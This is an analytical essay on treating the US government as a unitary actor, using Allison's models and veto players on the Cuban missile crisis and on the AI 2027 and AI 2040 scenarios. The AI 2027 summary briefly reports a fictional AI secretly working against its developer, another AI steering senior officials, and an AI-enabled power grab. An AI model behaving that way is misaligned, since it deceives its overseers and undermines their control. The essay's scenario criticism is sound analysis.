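# Treating the US government as a unitary actor in AI scenarios

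## What it means to treat a government as one actor

Narrative scenarios about advanced AI, which are dated stories of how the technology and the world's response to it might unfold, often contain sentences such as "the White House decides to put the leading laboratory under government control". This wording treats the US government as what political scientists call a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one set of beliefs and goals, whose decisions are carried out as made. People talk about governments this way every day, mostly without harm. It matters more in a scenario, because the author is predicting what a government will do or recommending what it should do, and the prediction depends on assumptions about how governments make and carry out decisions.

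The sentence about the laboratory contains three claims: a single decision-maker has perceived a danger, the same decision-maker has chosen a response, and other people have carried out that choice as made, so that the laboratory is now under government control. Any of these can be false while the others are true. An intelligence agency may know of a danger that the president's advisers have not heard about. The advisers may want incompatible things and agree on a measure that none of them proposed. Or the president may make a clear decision, but the department that receives the order may lack the staff, legal power or inclination to follow it.

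The standard treatment of the problem comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In a 1969 article and a 1971 book, he explained the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 using three different models of government. He later rewrote the book, *Essence of Decision*, with Philip Zelikow, a historian who had worked in the White House. In the preface, Allison and Zelikow (1999) concede that new evidence has shown some of the original explanations to be wrong and others insufficient. Critics have attacked the models themselves, including Stephen Krasner and Robert Art in the 1970s and Bendor and Hammond (1992) in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, but Allison's terms remain in use.

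### Allison's three models

The rational actor model, or Model I, formalizes the everyday way of talking about governments. Its unit of analysis is an action chosen by a nation or government. The government has one ranking of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would lead to, and it picks the option whose consequences rank highest. An analyst explains an action by finding the goal it served best, and predicts that the government will be less likely to take an option if the expected consequences get worse. Nuclear deterrence rests on this reasoning, since a country that expects devastating retaliation should not strike first. The model needs very little information, because an analyst can apply it by asking what a sensible person would do in the government's place. This ease is also a weakness. An imaginative analyst can find a goal that makes almost any action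 look optimal, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

Allison counted some less obvious stories as versions of this model. An analyst may put a leader or a small group in the nation's place and explain events by their aims. Or the analyst may acknowledge that a government contains hawks and doves, but explain everything it does after their dispute by the winning side's aims. A president-centred portrayal also fits the model if advisers may disagree but the president's decision settles the matter and everyone carries it out fully. Whether a scenario treats the government as one actor therefore depends as much on what happens after officials argue as on whether they argue.

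In the organizational process model, or Model II, the unit of analysis is the output of an organization. Large organizations, rather than presidents, photograph missile sites and board ships. They do so by following standard procedures, which they combine into a short list of rehearsed programs. Leaders can choose among the programs and make small changes to them, but they can rarely order a new one at short notice. Allison's example was Russia in 1914. By his account, Tsar Nicholas could mobilize his whole army or none of it, because the army had no program for mobilizing part.

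This kind of explanation identifies the routines that produced the action. The simplest prediction is that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Budgets change in small steps. Projects that require precise coordination among several organizations tend to go wrong, and an organization will resist tasks that conflict with its own goals. Allison allowed for sharper change in a few circumstances, chiefly a dramatic failure, a long budget shortage or a sudden abundance of money.

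The bureaucratic politics model, or Model III, takes as its unit of analysis the outcome of bargaining among officials. Each of them has separate responsibilities, sees different information and holds a share of power too small to settle the matter alone. Regular channels, such as the annual budget or the clearance of a diplomatic cable, determine who takes part and which office eventually acts. To explain what a government did, the analyst shows who was in the game, what each player wanted and what advantages each brought to it. Sometimes one side wins outright. More often the result is a compromise mixed with mistakes, and it may match nobody's intention. (Allison and Zelikow renamed Models II and III "organizational behavior" and "governmental politics"; the older names remain common.)

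This model's best-known prediction is that where officials stand on an issue depends on where they sit, meaning which office they hold. Allison tentatively credited the aphorism to the political scientist Don K. Price. As the model would predict, an admiral testified in the postwar dispute over the B-36 bomber that the plane was a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the Air Force praised its reach.

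Morton Halperin, a member of the Harvard group where Allison began this work and later a Pentagon official, developed the point in a 1974 book. In his account, officials see the information their own organization collects, answer to its staff and its allies in Congress, and come to believe, usually sincerely, that what keeps the organization healthy is what the country needs. An air force general who argues for bombers thinks he is arguing for national security. The rule describes a tendency. It works best on budgets and weapons purchases, where an organization's stake is plain, and less well on new problems or on officials who arrived with strong commitments of their own.

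### The blockade of Cuba, explained three times

On 14 October 1962 a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed western Cuba, and the next day analysts found Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles in the pictures. President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th and gathered a committee of advisers, the ExCom. On the 22nd he announced a naval "quarantine". The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* uses the term "limited sea blockade" for the operation up to that day. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The bargain remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades, according to Holland (2005) in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*.

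A rational actor account explains the US government's choice of a blockade by comparing its options. The advisers considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union double its missile capability against the United States and would have made American warnings worthless. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the sites. Approaching Castro would not have helped because he did not control the missiles. An invasion would have set American troops against some 20,000 Soviet ones, and a surprise air strike would have killed Russians and invited retaliation in Berlin or Turkey. The blockade was firm without being violent, it left Khrushchev to choose the next step, and any clash would come at sea in the Caribbean, where the United States was strongest.

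That explanation is reasonable, and much of it may be true. But it takes the list of options as given and starts on the day Kennedy saw the photographs, so it leaves out how the list was drawn up and why he saw them on that day.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, asked to work out the details, started from an existing plan for massive action against Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. The plan was large partly because American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed they had to bomb widely. In the second week of the crisis, a closer look showed that moving the missiles took six days. The staff reclassified them as "movable" and a small strike became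 an option again, but this was well after Kennedy had chosen the blockade. On this account, he rejected a strike based on the Air Force's existing plan without ever being properly shown the limited one he had asked for.

Allison's other main example of organizations at work was the date of the missiles' discovery, though later research has changed the story. In his version, the interagency committee that set targets for spy flights decided on 4 October to send a U-2 over western Cuba, and the plane flew ten days later. During those ten days, the State Department pressed for less risky alternatives such as drones, while the CIA and the Air Force disputed who should fly. The Defense Department preferred a pilot in uniform in case the Cubans shot the plane down. The CIA answered that this was an intelligence operation and that its own U-2s were better protected. Allison concluded that an old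 jurisdictional quarrel had delayed vital information.

Holland, drawing on records that the government declassified much later, places the main delay earlier and higher up. On the morning of 10 September McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, gave the same committee half an hour to answer three questions. One was whether anybody planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. By mid-afternoon Bundy had withdrawn approval for the remaining September flight over Cuba. A U-2 had gone down over China the day before, and at a meeting in Bundy's office that evening Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, argued that losing another would cause an international uproar. The officials replaced the one long flight with four short ones, two outside Cuban airspace and two over small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Nobody was photographing the west of the island when recognizable missile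 equipment arrived there on 17 and 18 September.

John McCone, the CIA director, objected strenuously on 4 October. The State Department won five more days of delay for a study of alternatives to the U-2. On 9 October Kennedy approved one brief flight over western Cuba. It took place on the 14th, after delays for bad weather and for training an Air Force pilot to fly the CIA's more powerful version of the plane. *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, also concludes that McCone demanded sweeping flights and got a curtailed one. By the time of the flight, 45 days had passed since anyone had photographed the area. The contest between the CIA and the Air Force added the pilot's training to the delay, but it can explain only a few days of the gap.

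Allison knew that officials had turned away from western Cuba on 10 September. In his account of the politics of the crisis, he described this as the reconnaissance committee's own decision and treated it separately from the October delay. Holland's evidence connects the two and attributes more of the delay to politics, but it does not support treating the government as a single decision-maker. No official issued a written ban on flights over western Cuba. The CIA stopped asking for them after Rusk and Bundy made it clear that the answer would be no, and participants in a meeting on 4 October argued somewhat heatedly about whether any limits existed. Bundy could later maintain that the president had approved every flight that anyone requested. Routine practices also caused some of the delay. The CIA cancelled a mission whenever forecasters expected more than 25 percent cloud, and Kennedy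 wanted each approved series finished before he would consider new requests. In the Caribbean storm season, these practices stretched four short flights out until 7 October.

A third detail, the position of the blockade line, remains unsettled. Kennedy's former aides wrote that he had ordered the Navy to stop ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think, and that the Navy had obeyed under protest. Allison inferred from the place and time of the first boarding that the destroyers had probably stayed on their original arc, 500 miles out. According to the Navy Department Library's account, Soviet merchant ships were still stopping at a 500-mile line on 31 October. This is consistent with Allison's inference but does not prove it, because a captain might stop where he expected to meet a warship even if none was there.

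The bureaucratic politics account begins with Kennedy's political position. Congressional elections were due on 6 November, and Republicans had made Cuba their main issue. In September, Kennedy had publicly denied that there were offensive missiles on the island and promised to act if any appeared. According to Allison, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued at the first ExCom meeting that the missiles changed little, because it made no great difference whether a missile came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. This view was strategically defensible, but it didn't help a president who had promised to act. McNamara soon saw that he had to offer a strong response, and he fell back on the blockade.

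Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, opposed a surprise attack on moral grounds and compared it to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel, joined them. By the time the president returned from a campaign engagement in Connecticut on the evening of Wednesday 17 October, the three men he trusted most had formed a coalition for the blockade. Sorensen gave him a memorandum whose strongest argument was that the air strike could not be surgical. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, McCone, Rusk, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson were on the other side. Allison thought that who supported each option mattered to the president almost as much as their reasons. He also thought the air strike might have prevailed if any one of several accidents had turned out differently, for example if someone had examined the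 Air Force's estimate. On Thursday evening the president tentatively chose the blockade.

This part of the story calls for some caution because Allison based it on interviews and on memoirs by Kennedy's friends, before anyone had published transcripts of Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings. Allison and Zelikow used those transcripts for the new edition and kept a chapter section on the politics of the choice. Robert Kennedy's role seems the most open to doubt. In Holland's account of the September meeting, he taunts Rusk for having "no guts", wants the flights over Cuba to continue, and generally agrees with McCone about the island. He may still have argued against the air strike a month later, but he does not appear cautious in the earlier record, and the memoirists had reasons to remember him as the voice of conscience. Allison had less evidence about the Soviet side, and his account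 of it was less accurate. In 1971 he supposed that Khrushchev had a crisis committee like Kennedy's and even named its members, but Soviet records later showed that those men had not been with Khrushchev.

The coalition is also hard to explain with Halperin's rule. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs took opposite sides although they belonged to the same department, and being attorney general doesn't predict a view on blockades. The rule better explains the position of the Chiefs, who wanted to carry out the invasion they had plans for, and that of Rusk in September, when he spoke for the department that would have had to explain a lost plane to the world.

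### Congress, courts and states

Allison's models mostly concern the executive branch. They cover Congress only briefly, as a source of pressure, and hardly mention courts or state governments. For a question such as who may regulate an industry, that leaves out much of the American system. George Tsebelis's concept of veto players, defined in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), helps fill this gap. Veto players are the individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. For ordinary legislation in the United States, they are the House, the Senate and the president, although two thirds of each chamber can override a presidential veto.

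Suppose, for example, that the strictness of a regulation runs from 0 to 10 and the present law is at 3. The president, House and Senate will each accept any new law that is at least as close to their own ideal as the present one. A president whose ideal is 8 will accept anything from 3 upwards, a House at 6 will accept 3 to 9, and a Senate at 5 will accept 3 to 7. All three can therefore agree on a law between 3 and 7. If the Senate's ideal were 2 instead, it would accept only 1 to 3, and the law would stay at 3 even if the president were popular, determined and right about the danger.

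*Veto Players*, a later book by Tsebelis, generalizes the result. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their preferences diverge. This gives judges and civil servants more independence. If an agency or a court reads a law in a way the president dislikes, the president needs both chambers to agree to a statute correcting it, and they may not.

Courts and states, which are not among the three American players in that example, block policies differently. A court can halt a measure after it is adopted if somebody sues and wins, but does not have to approve it beforehand. States cannot veto a federal statute, but they can pass their own laws, which stand until a court strikes them down or a valid federal law displaces them (preemption). Anyone who wants a single national rule therefore has to override state laws, usually through an act of Congress, which must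 pass the House and the Senate. Presidents avoid much of this when an existing statute gives them the power they need, so it helps to check which law an official relied on in any particular case.

### The unitary actor and the unitary executive

American lawyers use the word "unitary" differently, to describe a constitutional doctrine called unitary executive theory. Its supporters hold that Article II gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct executive branch officials and dismiss those who refuse. The doctrine is about who has the right to command, which doesn't settle whether the government behaves as one actor when it is given a command.

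A person can accept the legal doctrine in full and still expect a divided government. The president had authority over the Navy and the State Department long before the current arguments about dismissing the heads of independent agencies. Franklin Roosevelt still complained that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed until he was exhausted and finding it just as it had been. Wider powers of dismissal would make open refusal rarer and might well make the executive branch act more like a single actor. Such powers would not have produced a smaller bombing plan in October 1962, because nobody was refusing anything. The doctrine also covers only the executive branch, so it gives the president no vote in Congress and no control over state legislatures.

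### Four questions for any case

The three models and the idea of veto players are easier to use as four questions than as rival theories. An analyst can ask the same questions about a historical episode, a current dispute or a page of a scenario.

1. Who could act alone? Some officials have both the legal power and the means to do a thing without asking anybody. Kennedy could send ships to sea on his own authority.

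2. Whose consent did the action need? The law names some of these people and practice adds others. Kennedy's advisers believed that other countries might treat the blockade as illegal without a two-thirds vote in the Organization of American States. Rusk had no formal veto over spy flights, and for several weeks he came close to having one in practice.

3. Which routines shaped the options? Someone drew up the list from which the leader chose, usually out of plans, forms and categories that already existed. It is worth asking what the leader wanted and did not find on the list.

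4. How far did the outcome match the decision? This takes a record of what the official ordered and a separate record of what people then did, with dates. Memoirs by those who gave the order are weak evidence on this point, as the dispute about the blockade line suggests.

"The White House decided" is a fair description of what happened if one person had the power to act, needed nobody's agreement, could choose from a full range of options and got what he ordered.

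## How AI 2027 portrays Washington

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. At the start of his chapter on this forecast, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government "will wake from its slumber", as if it were one person. In the same opening, "the national security state" gets involved, and the story ends in a secure room for handling secrets. Aschenbrenner doesn't say in this opening which department would run the project or which law would authorize it.

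Aschenbrenner does mention divided power elsewhere in the essay. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his line that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". He offers this as reassurance, but an institution that can restrain a project later can often refuse it money or consent at the start, so the same checks make his forecast of a state takeover less certain. A forum post, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, disputes the forecast more directly. It finds his premises believable, including that AGI will be essential to military competition, but does not accept that a takeover follows. In Allison's terms, Aschenbrenner has made a rational actor argument, because he shows that the government would have a strong reason to act and infers that it will.

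*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, includes many characters in Washington. It tells a chronological story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems, named Agent-2, Agent-3 and so on, take over most of the work of AI research. By September, Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control.

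AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the officials, companies and states in an unfolding crisis. It states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it recommends neither ending, so it is fair to ask whether the US government would behave as it describes.

### The government's actions, sorted by model

Many of the government's actions in *AI 2027* fit one of Allison's models at first and another by the end. Officials disagree or bargain about what to do, and then the decision takes effect as if a single actor had made it. In the table below, "rational actor" includes the president-centred version of that model.

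| When | Action | Closest model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon buys more of OpenBrain's services | Organizational process | Procurement routines slow the work |
| February 2027 | The president declines to nationalize OpenBrain and adds security terms to its contract | Bureaucratic politics, then rational actor | Officials disagree and advisers persuade him, but nobody obstructs the new terms |
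| February 2027 | The president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent | Rational actor | He is retaliating for a theft, and only Chinese defences limit the damage |
| July 2027 | Rival companies fail to get OpenBrain regulated | Bureaucratic politics | They lobby too late, because OpenBrain has the president's support |
| August 2027 | The White House tightens chip exports and wiretaps OpenBrain's staff | Rational actor | Both measures serve the goal of winning the race |
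| August 2027 | Officials prepare plans for taking data centres, striking Chinese ones and containing a rogue AI | Organizational process, faintly | Separate groups prepare options in advance |
| October 2027 | Congress issues subpoenas | Bureaucratic politics | Legislators have aims of their own |
| October 2027 | The White House creates a joint committee to oversee OpenBrain but leaves its chief executive in place | Bureaucratic politics | Employee protests make officials back off |
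| November 2027 (race) | The president passes up a treaty to pause AI development | Rational actor | OpenBrain's leaders persuade him, which settles it |
| November 2027 (slowdown) | The president shuts down five rival AGI projects | Bureaucratic politics, then rational actor | He bargains with their chiefs, and nobody obstructs the result |
| July 2028 (slowdown) | The United States and China agree on a treaty | Rational actor | Both sides begin replacing their chips, with no Senate vote in the story |

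### Signs of a divided government

AI 2027 shows organizational routine most clearly in late 2026. The Department of Defense wants OpenBrain's help with cyber operations, data analysis and research, but its bureaucracy and procurement process make integration slow. Kokotajlo and colleagues specify in a footnote that the arrangement is an Other Transaction Authority contract, a flexible agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules, with a high priority rating. They add that they are not at all confident about this detail and chose it to be concrete.

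AI 2027 portrays a bureaucracy that is slow to adopt OpenBrain's technology but quick to control the company. The slow adoption has no later consequences. Officials use the same contract with OpenBrain to impose security requirements in February 2027 and to set up the joint committee in October. By May, the contract also requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to hold a security clearance within two months. Most of the clearances arrive in time, although real background investigations often take many months.

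Officials also know different things. In January 2027 only a small group, which the authors call the silo, knows what Agent-2 can do. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, it contains 200 people from OpenBrain and 50 government officials:

- 15 from the White House
- 10 from the Department of Defense
- 10 from the Department of Energy
- 10 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
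- 5 from the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AI 2027 lists the people who know what Agent-2 can do, and the list mentions nobody from Congress or the State Department. It does include several Chinese spies inside the project, so the Chinese government knows more about Agent-2 than most US officials do.

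*AI 2027* limits knowledge of the latest models to a few offices, which is realistic, since governments do restrict secrets this way, but it also strengthens the president. In May 2027 news of the models is still spreading slowly through the government, and the president and his advisers remain the best informed. OpenBrain briefs them directly because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch. Kennedy, by contrast, depended in 1962 on agencies that had spent weeks arguing over whether and how to photograph western Cuba. OpenBrain has its own interests, though, and when the president worries in August about whether the AI systems are loyal, the company reassures him that they are fully obedient.

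The story comes closest to Allison's bureaucratic politics in the February 2027 briefing. OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council (the president's forum for foreign and defence policy), the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute. Defence officials see a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials think it is too early. A staffer drafts a memo of options, from business as usual to full nationalization. The president follows his advisers from the tech industry, who warn him against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs".

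Halperin's rule about where officials stand fits this scene well. The Defense Department sees a weapon, and people from the industry oppose public ownership of it. But the scene doesn't show organizations shaping the options. When Kennedy asked for an option to strike Cuba from the air, the Air Force's existing plans determined what the strike would look like. In this scene, a single staffer can present the president with the full range of options, and no department has to explain which ones it could carry out. The AI Safety Institute attends the briefing, but *AI 2027* doesn't report what the institute's staff thought.

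Congress enters the story in October 2027, after a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo on the evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. Legislators subpoena administration officials, OpenBrain's executives and members of its safety team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. Congress is acting independently and against the administration's wishes, but the subpoenas lead to nothing in either ending. Its main contribution after that is in the slowdown ending, where it passes some payments for displaced workers, similar to those of the COVID pandemic.

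OpenBrain's employees are a more effective obstacle to the White House, which considers replacing the company's chief executive but gives up after their intense protests. The employees have no formal veto, yet they block something the president's staff wanted, much as Rusk did with the flights over Cuba. The White House settles for the Oversight Committee, where several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders.

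That committee then decides whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally. In the race ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two people changing sides would reverse either result, which suggests that the authors regard the decision as close. But readers can learn little from the vote about divisions within the government, because the committee includes both officials and executives and AI 2027 does not report who voted which way.

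In the ending where the concerned researchers lose the vote, they have no recourse. In the other ending they win, but a strong faction still wants to go faster, and OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running while locking the shared memory its copies use to communicate. Bureaucratic politics predicts this kind of compromise, although this one happens inside the company.

### Where the divisions stop mattering

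In July 2027 OpenBrain's competitors push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because OpenBrain has enough support from the president. A president could plausibly block such regulation, since the veto makes it far easier to stop a federal law than to make one, and presidents have considerable influence over what executive agencies propose. The president's support protects OpenBrain less well against state legislatures and private lawsuits, which the president does not control.

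The next month, the White House worries about losing the US lead over China and makes a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production and contracts for national defence. Under the plan, the government would take the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for DeepCent.

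Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in footnote 71 that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. They add that the government could perhaps win them over by bringing them into the project.

In the slowdown ending, the president negotiates with the company chiefs, who want to keep their power and distrust OpenBrain's safety record. They agree to a soft form of nationalization in return for concessions, including places in the project. He then uses the DPA to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. According to another footnote, this is politically and legally possible because the chiefs don't sue and accept token payments instead of holding out for enormous ones.

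The agreement is a reasonable result of bargaining. The president can threaten to use a statute, OpenBrain is far ahead, and an executive may value a seat on the body that controls superhuman AI more than a company about to become irrelevant. In exchange for the agreement, the president shares control.

AI 2027 also treats each rival company as a unitary actor. It takes the chief executive's consent as the company's and mentions no one else inside the company. Companies have boards, shareholders and lenders, and customers may hold contracts for the same computing power. A shareholder who sees a valuable data centre transferred for a token payment has an obvious reason to sue, whatever the chief executive has promised. The DPA is also less necessary if everyone agrees, since companies can sell their assets voluntarily. Its legal reach matters most when somebody refuses, and AI 2027 leaves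 out that case.

The bargain creates a committee of ten to twenty people, including the president, split roughly evenly between executives and government officials. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI systems' goals and rules. In 2028 its members support different presidential candidates. They agree to give both major parties the same access to AI campaign advice, partly because they fear that someone would otherwise blow the whistle, and they expect Congress and the courts to react badly if a committee decided the election. This part of *AI 2027* contains more bargaining than any other, but almost all of it is among committee members rather than with the departments, Congress or the states.

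Other actions meet no resistance, and no American official in the story refuses, delays or reinterprets a presidential order. In August 2027 the White House calms the public with job training and unemployment insurance, although new spending on that scale would ordinarily need approval from Congress. In July 2028 the United States and China agree to a treaty and start replacing their AI chips. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a formal treaty. Presidents often avoid this by making executive agreements, but AI 2027 does not specify which route the president took, or which law obliges private owners to replace their chips.

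AI 2027 does explain why the government is united late in the story. In the race ending, from December 2027, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5. Within months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, brokering favours between them and guiding them all in the same direction. In an appendix on power grabs, Kokotajlo and colleagues also warn that a president who replaced subordinates with loyal AI systems could make the entire executive branch serve his own political agenda.

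That warning makes sense only if human subordinates currently limit what a president can do. But earlier in 2027, those subordinates impose clearances, run wiretaps and rewrite contracts without visible resistance, and the AI advisers cannot explain their compliance. AI 2027 needs a different argument for those months, and its only argument about Congress and the courts is in a footnote.

### Why Congress and the courts cannot stop OpenBrain

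AI 2027 presents the executive branch as basically the only actor that can still stop OpenBrain in February 2027. In footnote 48, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that Congress and the courts are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president (or both). They also write that OpenBrain has reason to want the White House as a friend, because it can cut red tape, help with security and preempt state legislation, and might even act to slow down OpenBrain's competitors.

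This argument is about institutions, so it answers the objection that AI 2027 overlooks them. Each part can be checked separately.

AI 2027 portrays Washington as too slow to intervene as OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-4 between January and September 2027. Congress rarely passes a major regulatory law in nine months, so the premise is strong for that kind of law. It is weaker for emergency spending. Congress approved the first COVID payments in March 2020, about two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency, and AI 2027 has it pass similar payments in the slowdown ending. Courts can also act quickly, since a judge can order a temporary halt within days even though full lawsuits take years. Their main obstacle is that someone must bring a legal claim, and without a statute restricting AI development it is hard to say which law OpenBrain would be breaking. AI 2027 would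 make a stronger case by describing the courts as lacking grounds to intervene rather than as too slow.

Division and deference lead to different predictions about Congress. A deferential Congress would not stop OpenBrain, but it would pass what the White House asked for. A divided Congress might neither stop OpenBrain nor pass those requests. In October 2027 the story's Congress is sending subpoenas to the president's officials, so at least the opposition is clearly not deferential. Division better explains why Congress does not do more, but it also hurts the president whenever he needs a statute, an appropriation or the Senate's consent to a treaty.

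Lack of information can explain Congress's inaction until October, because the silo includes nobody from Congress. It no longer can once the whistleblower's memo is in the newspaper. The leak may come too late for Congress to affect the vote on Agent-4, since the committee's decision is only weeks away. But that doesn't explain Congress's inaction over the next eleven months of the slowdown ending, when the president merges the American AGI projects and agrees to a treaty. In September 2028 the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI systems, and the vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow. Most of the public accepts this claim, though nobody tests it.

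Preempting state laws usually takes an act of Congress, so this benefit to OpenBrain depends on the institution that the same footnote describes as slow and divided. The real campaign to override state AI laws ran into the same dependence on Congress. States appear in the argument only as a source of laws that the White House can remove, not as governments that might restrain the company while federal officials argue.

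The footnote therefore supports a narrower claim than the story uses. It gives decent reasons to think that Congress and the courts would not stop OpenBrain by themselves in early 2027. But if they are slow and divided, the status quo survives, and a president who wants to change it faces the same slowness. The only actor able to stop a company is also not necessarily able to merge it with five others.

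### Which criticisms apply

*AI 2027* portrays Washington as centred on the president rather than as strictly unitary. Officials disagree, agencies know different things, and Congress opposes the administration, but these divisions mostly matter before the president decides. After that, the decision takes effect unless China or, in one case, OpenBrain's own employees prevent it.

*AI 2027* does not portray the government as one mind, and it explains why it gives Congress a small part, so it would be wrong to criticize it for assuming a single mind or overlooking Congress. The forum writer's objection to Aschenbrenner also doesn't easily apply, because the president in *AI 2027* considers full nationalization in February 2027 and declines it, and the consolidation nine months later comes from a bargain with the companies rather than directly from the military value of AI.

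Criticism of how decisions are carried out is much stronger. AI 2027 gives the president a full list of options, officials who comply, and company chiefs who can commit their entire companies. It rarely specifies which legal power an official is using or what happens to people who object. A reader who accepts every technical forecast in the scenario could still doubt these parts.

Treating the government as a unitary actor matters less in the race ending of AI 2027, which requires very little from the president. In November 2027, China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public favours negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning, and he nods. A divided government could produce the same result, because continuing an existing project requires no new law or agreement among departments.

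The slowdown ending requires much more from Washington. OpenBrain loses its lead when it switches to safer systems, then slowly regains it because the merger under the Defense Production Act (DPA) has given it five times DeepCent's computing power. Without the merger, OpenBrain would have 20 percent of the world's computing power, only twice DeepCent's 10 percent.

AI 2027 says that this ending came from looking for the events most likely to leave humans in control, starting from a difficult situation, and that it was harder to write than the race ending. It never claims that this hopeful path is probable, so calling the merger unlikely is not enough to refute it. But the path is less reassuring than it may seem, because it depends on five chief executives agreeing to the merger and so preventing a legal and political fight that AI 2027 itself calls a nightmare.

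## How AI 2040 portrays Washington

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, a second narrative scenario, this time about a future the group would like to see. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything) until 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. *AI 2040* describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but presents it as plausible enough to aim for.

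AI 2040 is a recommendation, so it can make assumptions that a forecast cannot. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some of the writing to AI 2040, explains the main one in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. America is wise "by narrative fiat" and makes only good choices, while all other countries behave as they naturally would, including trying to thwart America when they have reason to. The AI Futures Project therefore worked hard to show that China would agree. But this assumption treats "America" as one actor. It might cover only the president, or also Congress, the courts, fifty state governments and the companies that own the computers.

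### What the American side has to do

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. Both candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", according to a line a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarizes the plot, in which one of these bold agendas takes effect in 2029. By then a run of alarming AI systems has convinced the government that it is losing control. Analysts still insist that if the United States slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage. The president proposes joint regulation to China, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

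Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. It depends on controlling AI chips. The two governments tell the few companies that design and make these chips to sell only to licensed customers. They also trace the chips already in use and move them into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can inspect them. AI 2040 estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. AI companies keep training and selling models in these data centres, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

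The table below lists the main American steps in the scenario. The middle column follows summaries by Alexander, the blogger hardlyworking1 (*Executive summary*) and Buteau (*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*). In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman accuses the scenario of neglecting certain institutions, and the right-hand column applies that criticism to each step.

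| Step | Who acts in the story | Whose consent US law would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agreement with China | The president | Two thirds of the Senate for a formal treaty |
| Suspend new training runs during negotiations | The United States and China, then other countries | Congress, unless an existing statute is broad enough |
| Restrict new chips to licensed buyers | The two governments, through the chip companies | The Commerce Department for exports; probably Congress for domestic sales |
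| Trace existing chips | The two governments, using company sales records | Courts, if owners resist |
| Move the chips to data centres open to Chinese auditors | The two governments | Congress for powers and money; courts on property claims; security agencies; states on energy and construction |
| Make AI companies share their research | The joint regulatory regime | Congress; courts on trade secrets and free speech |
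| Set and raise the ceiling on capabilities | Regulators, with the president settling disputes with China | Congress, to give the regulators their powers |
| Auction permits for automation and pay a "citizen's dividend" | "Governments" and "the electorate" | Congress |
| Confine AI-driven industry to monitored zones | The United States, China and observer countries | Congress; states on land use |
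| Put new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada | The United States and China | The host countries; the Commerce Department for chip exports |
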